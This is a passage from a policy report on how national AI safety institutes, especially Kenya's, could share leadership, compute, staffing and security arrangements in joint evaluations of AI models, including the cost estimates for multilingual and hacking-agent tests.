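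Kenya contributed knowledge that the other institutes lacked, while Singapore decided how to score the results. Kenya could argue for a stricter standard on a fraud task, but the published records show no right to insist on one.

### Remedies and their cost

Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one part of a joint exercise, including its scoring. They also want participants to have their own access to models and computing power, written multi-year terms, and the right to publish separately and to reuse tests they helped build. For African institutes, they recommend long-term funding for staff and equipment, since a project grant ends just as the next model comes out. They say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

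Under the proposal, the nine institutes could divide the tests among themselves. Kenya could run the fraud tasks for everyone while Singapore ran the privacy tasks. The total number of tests would stay the same, which would avoid the cost of having every institute run every test.

Running a multilingual test is also cheap. Gemma 2 27B has 27 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it needs 54 gigabytes of memory and fits on one large AI chip. At 30 seconds per answer, generating 699 answers would take about six hours and cost less than $20 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The expensive part is reading the answers, which would take one person about 35 hours at three minutes each, and Kenya already supplied that work.

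Kenya could even repeat that test without asking Singapore. Vij and colleagues say that the prompts and measures are publicly available through Moonshot, and anyone can download the two models. Kenya therefore mainly lacks the time and staff for this exercise. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat because one of the agents and one of the judges were closed models, which their developers could change or withdraw.

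Tests of hacking agents need more computing power. A full run of 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, could use almost 3 billion tokens per model. But Seah and colleagues found little benefit from more than five attempts per puzzle or more than a million tokens per attempt. Using those limits would cut the maximum by 80 percent. The lower limits might not suit better agents, which could use more tokens to solve harder puzzles.

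It is also unclear whether other institutes would accept a cheaper test. *Best Practice*, the guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a small trial run before a full test and several attempts at each question. But it doesn't specify whether tests that use less computing power count as good practice, or which steps a tester short of money should put first. The network's members could settle this by running a full test and a cheaper one on the same models and publishing how much the results differed.

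Staff may be the hardest cost to reduce. Adan and colleagues estimate that the agent report had 14 Australian authors, 12 from Singapore, 11 from Britain and four from Kenya. Those four would have to take on software and statistics as well as translation. Other countries borrow people for this work. Australia drew on five outside organisations for the multilingual exercise, including a university institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya could do the same with its universities, but it would need to pay researchers for their time, because volunteers with teaching duties can't be expected to meet testing deadlines.

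Requiring every member to lead something could also produce a bad test if a small institute took on too much. Letting an institute lead a narrow subject while another checks its work would be safer. Kenya's set of ten fraud tasks is a reasonable size to start with.

### The security objection

Anyone could already download Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so running them in Nairobi would not have increased the risk of theft. For models that are not public, a developer might reasonably worry that giving more institutes access would make them easier to steal.

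Kenya could test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's computers, as ordinary business customers do, and could choose its own questions and scoring. But the developer could close the account, and a third government could press it to do so, as Britain's experience in 2026 shows. A contract for several years would protect Kenya more against the developer's own decision to close the account than against pressure from a third government.

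The objection is much stronger when testers need to examine a model's inner workings, which Adan and colleagues want developers to allow where a test requires it. Anyone who copied a closed model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so a secure laboratory run by a trusted partner would be a better place for such work than ten separate offices. Kenyan engineers could travel there and run tests they had designed. They would still depend on the host but would no longer have to accept results someone else had produced.

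Some questions need protection too, for the reasons that Canada's institute gave. But a test of whether an agent writes scam messages in Kiswahili is much less sensitive than one about biological weapons. Institutes could publish the failure rates, because criminals would learn little from knowing that a model failed 40 percent of the time. The institutes could share the prompts that caused the failures with only the developer and other testers.

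In the next joint exercise, Kenya could choose the scoring for its fraud tasks and run them on an open model in Nairobi. This would require a rented chip, a few engineers and the annotators who already took part. Singapore could check a sample of the results, as other institutes checked Singapore's English results in the agent exercise.
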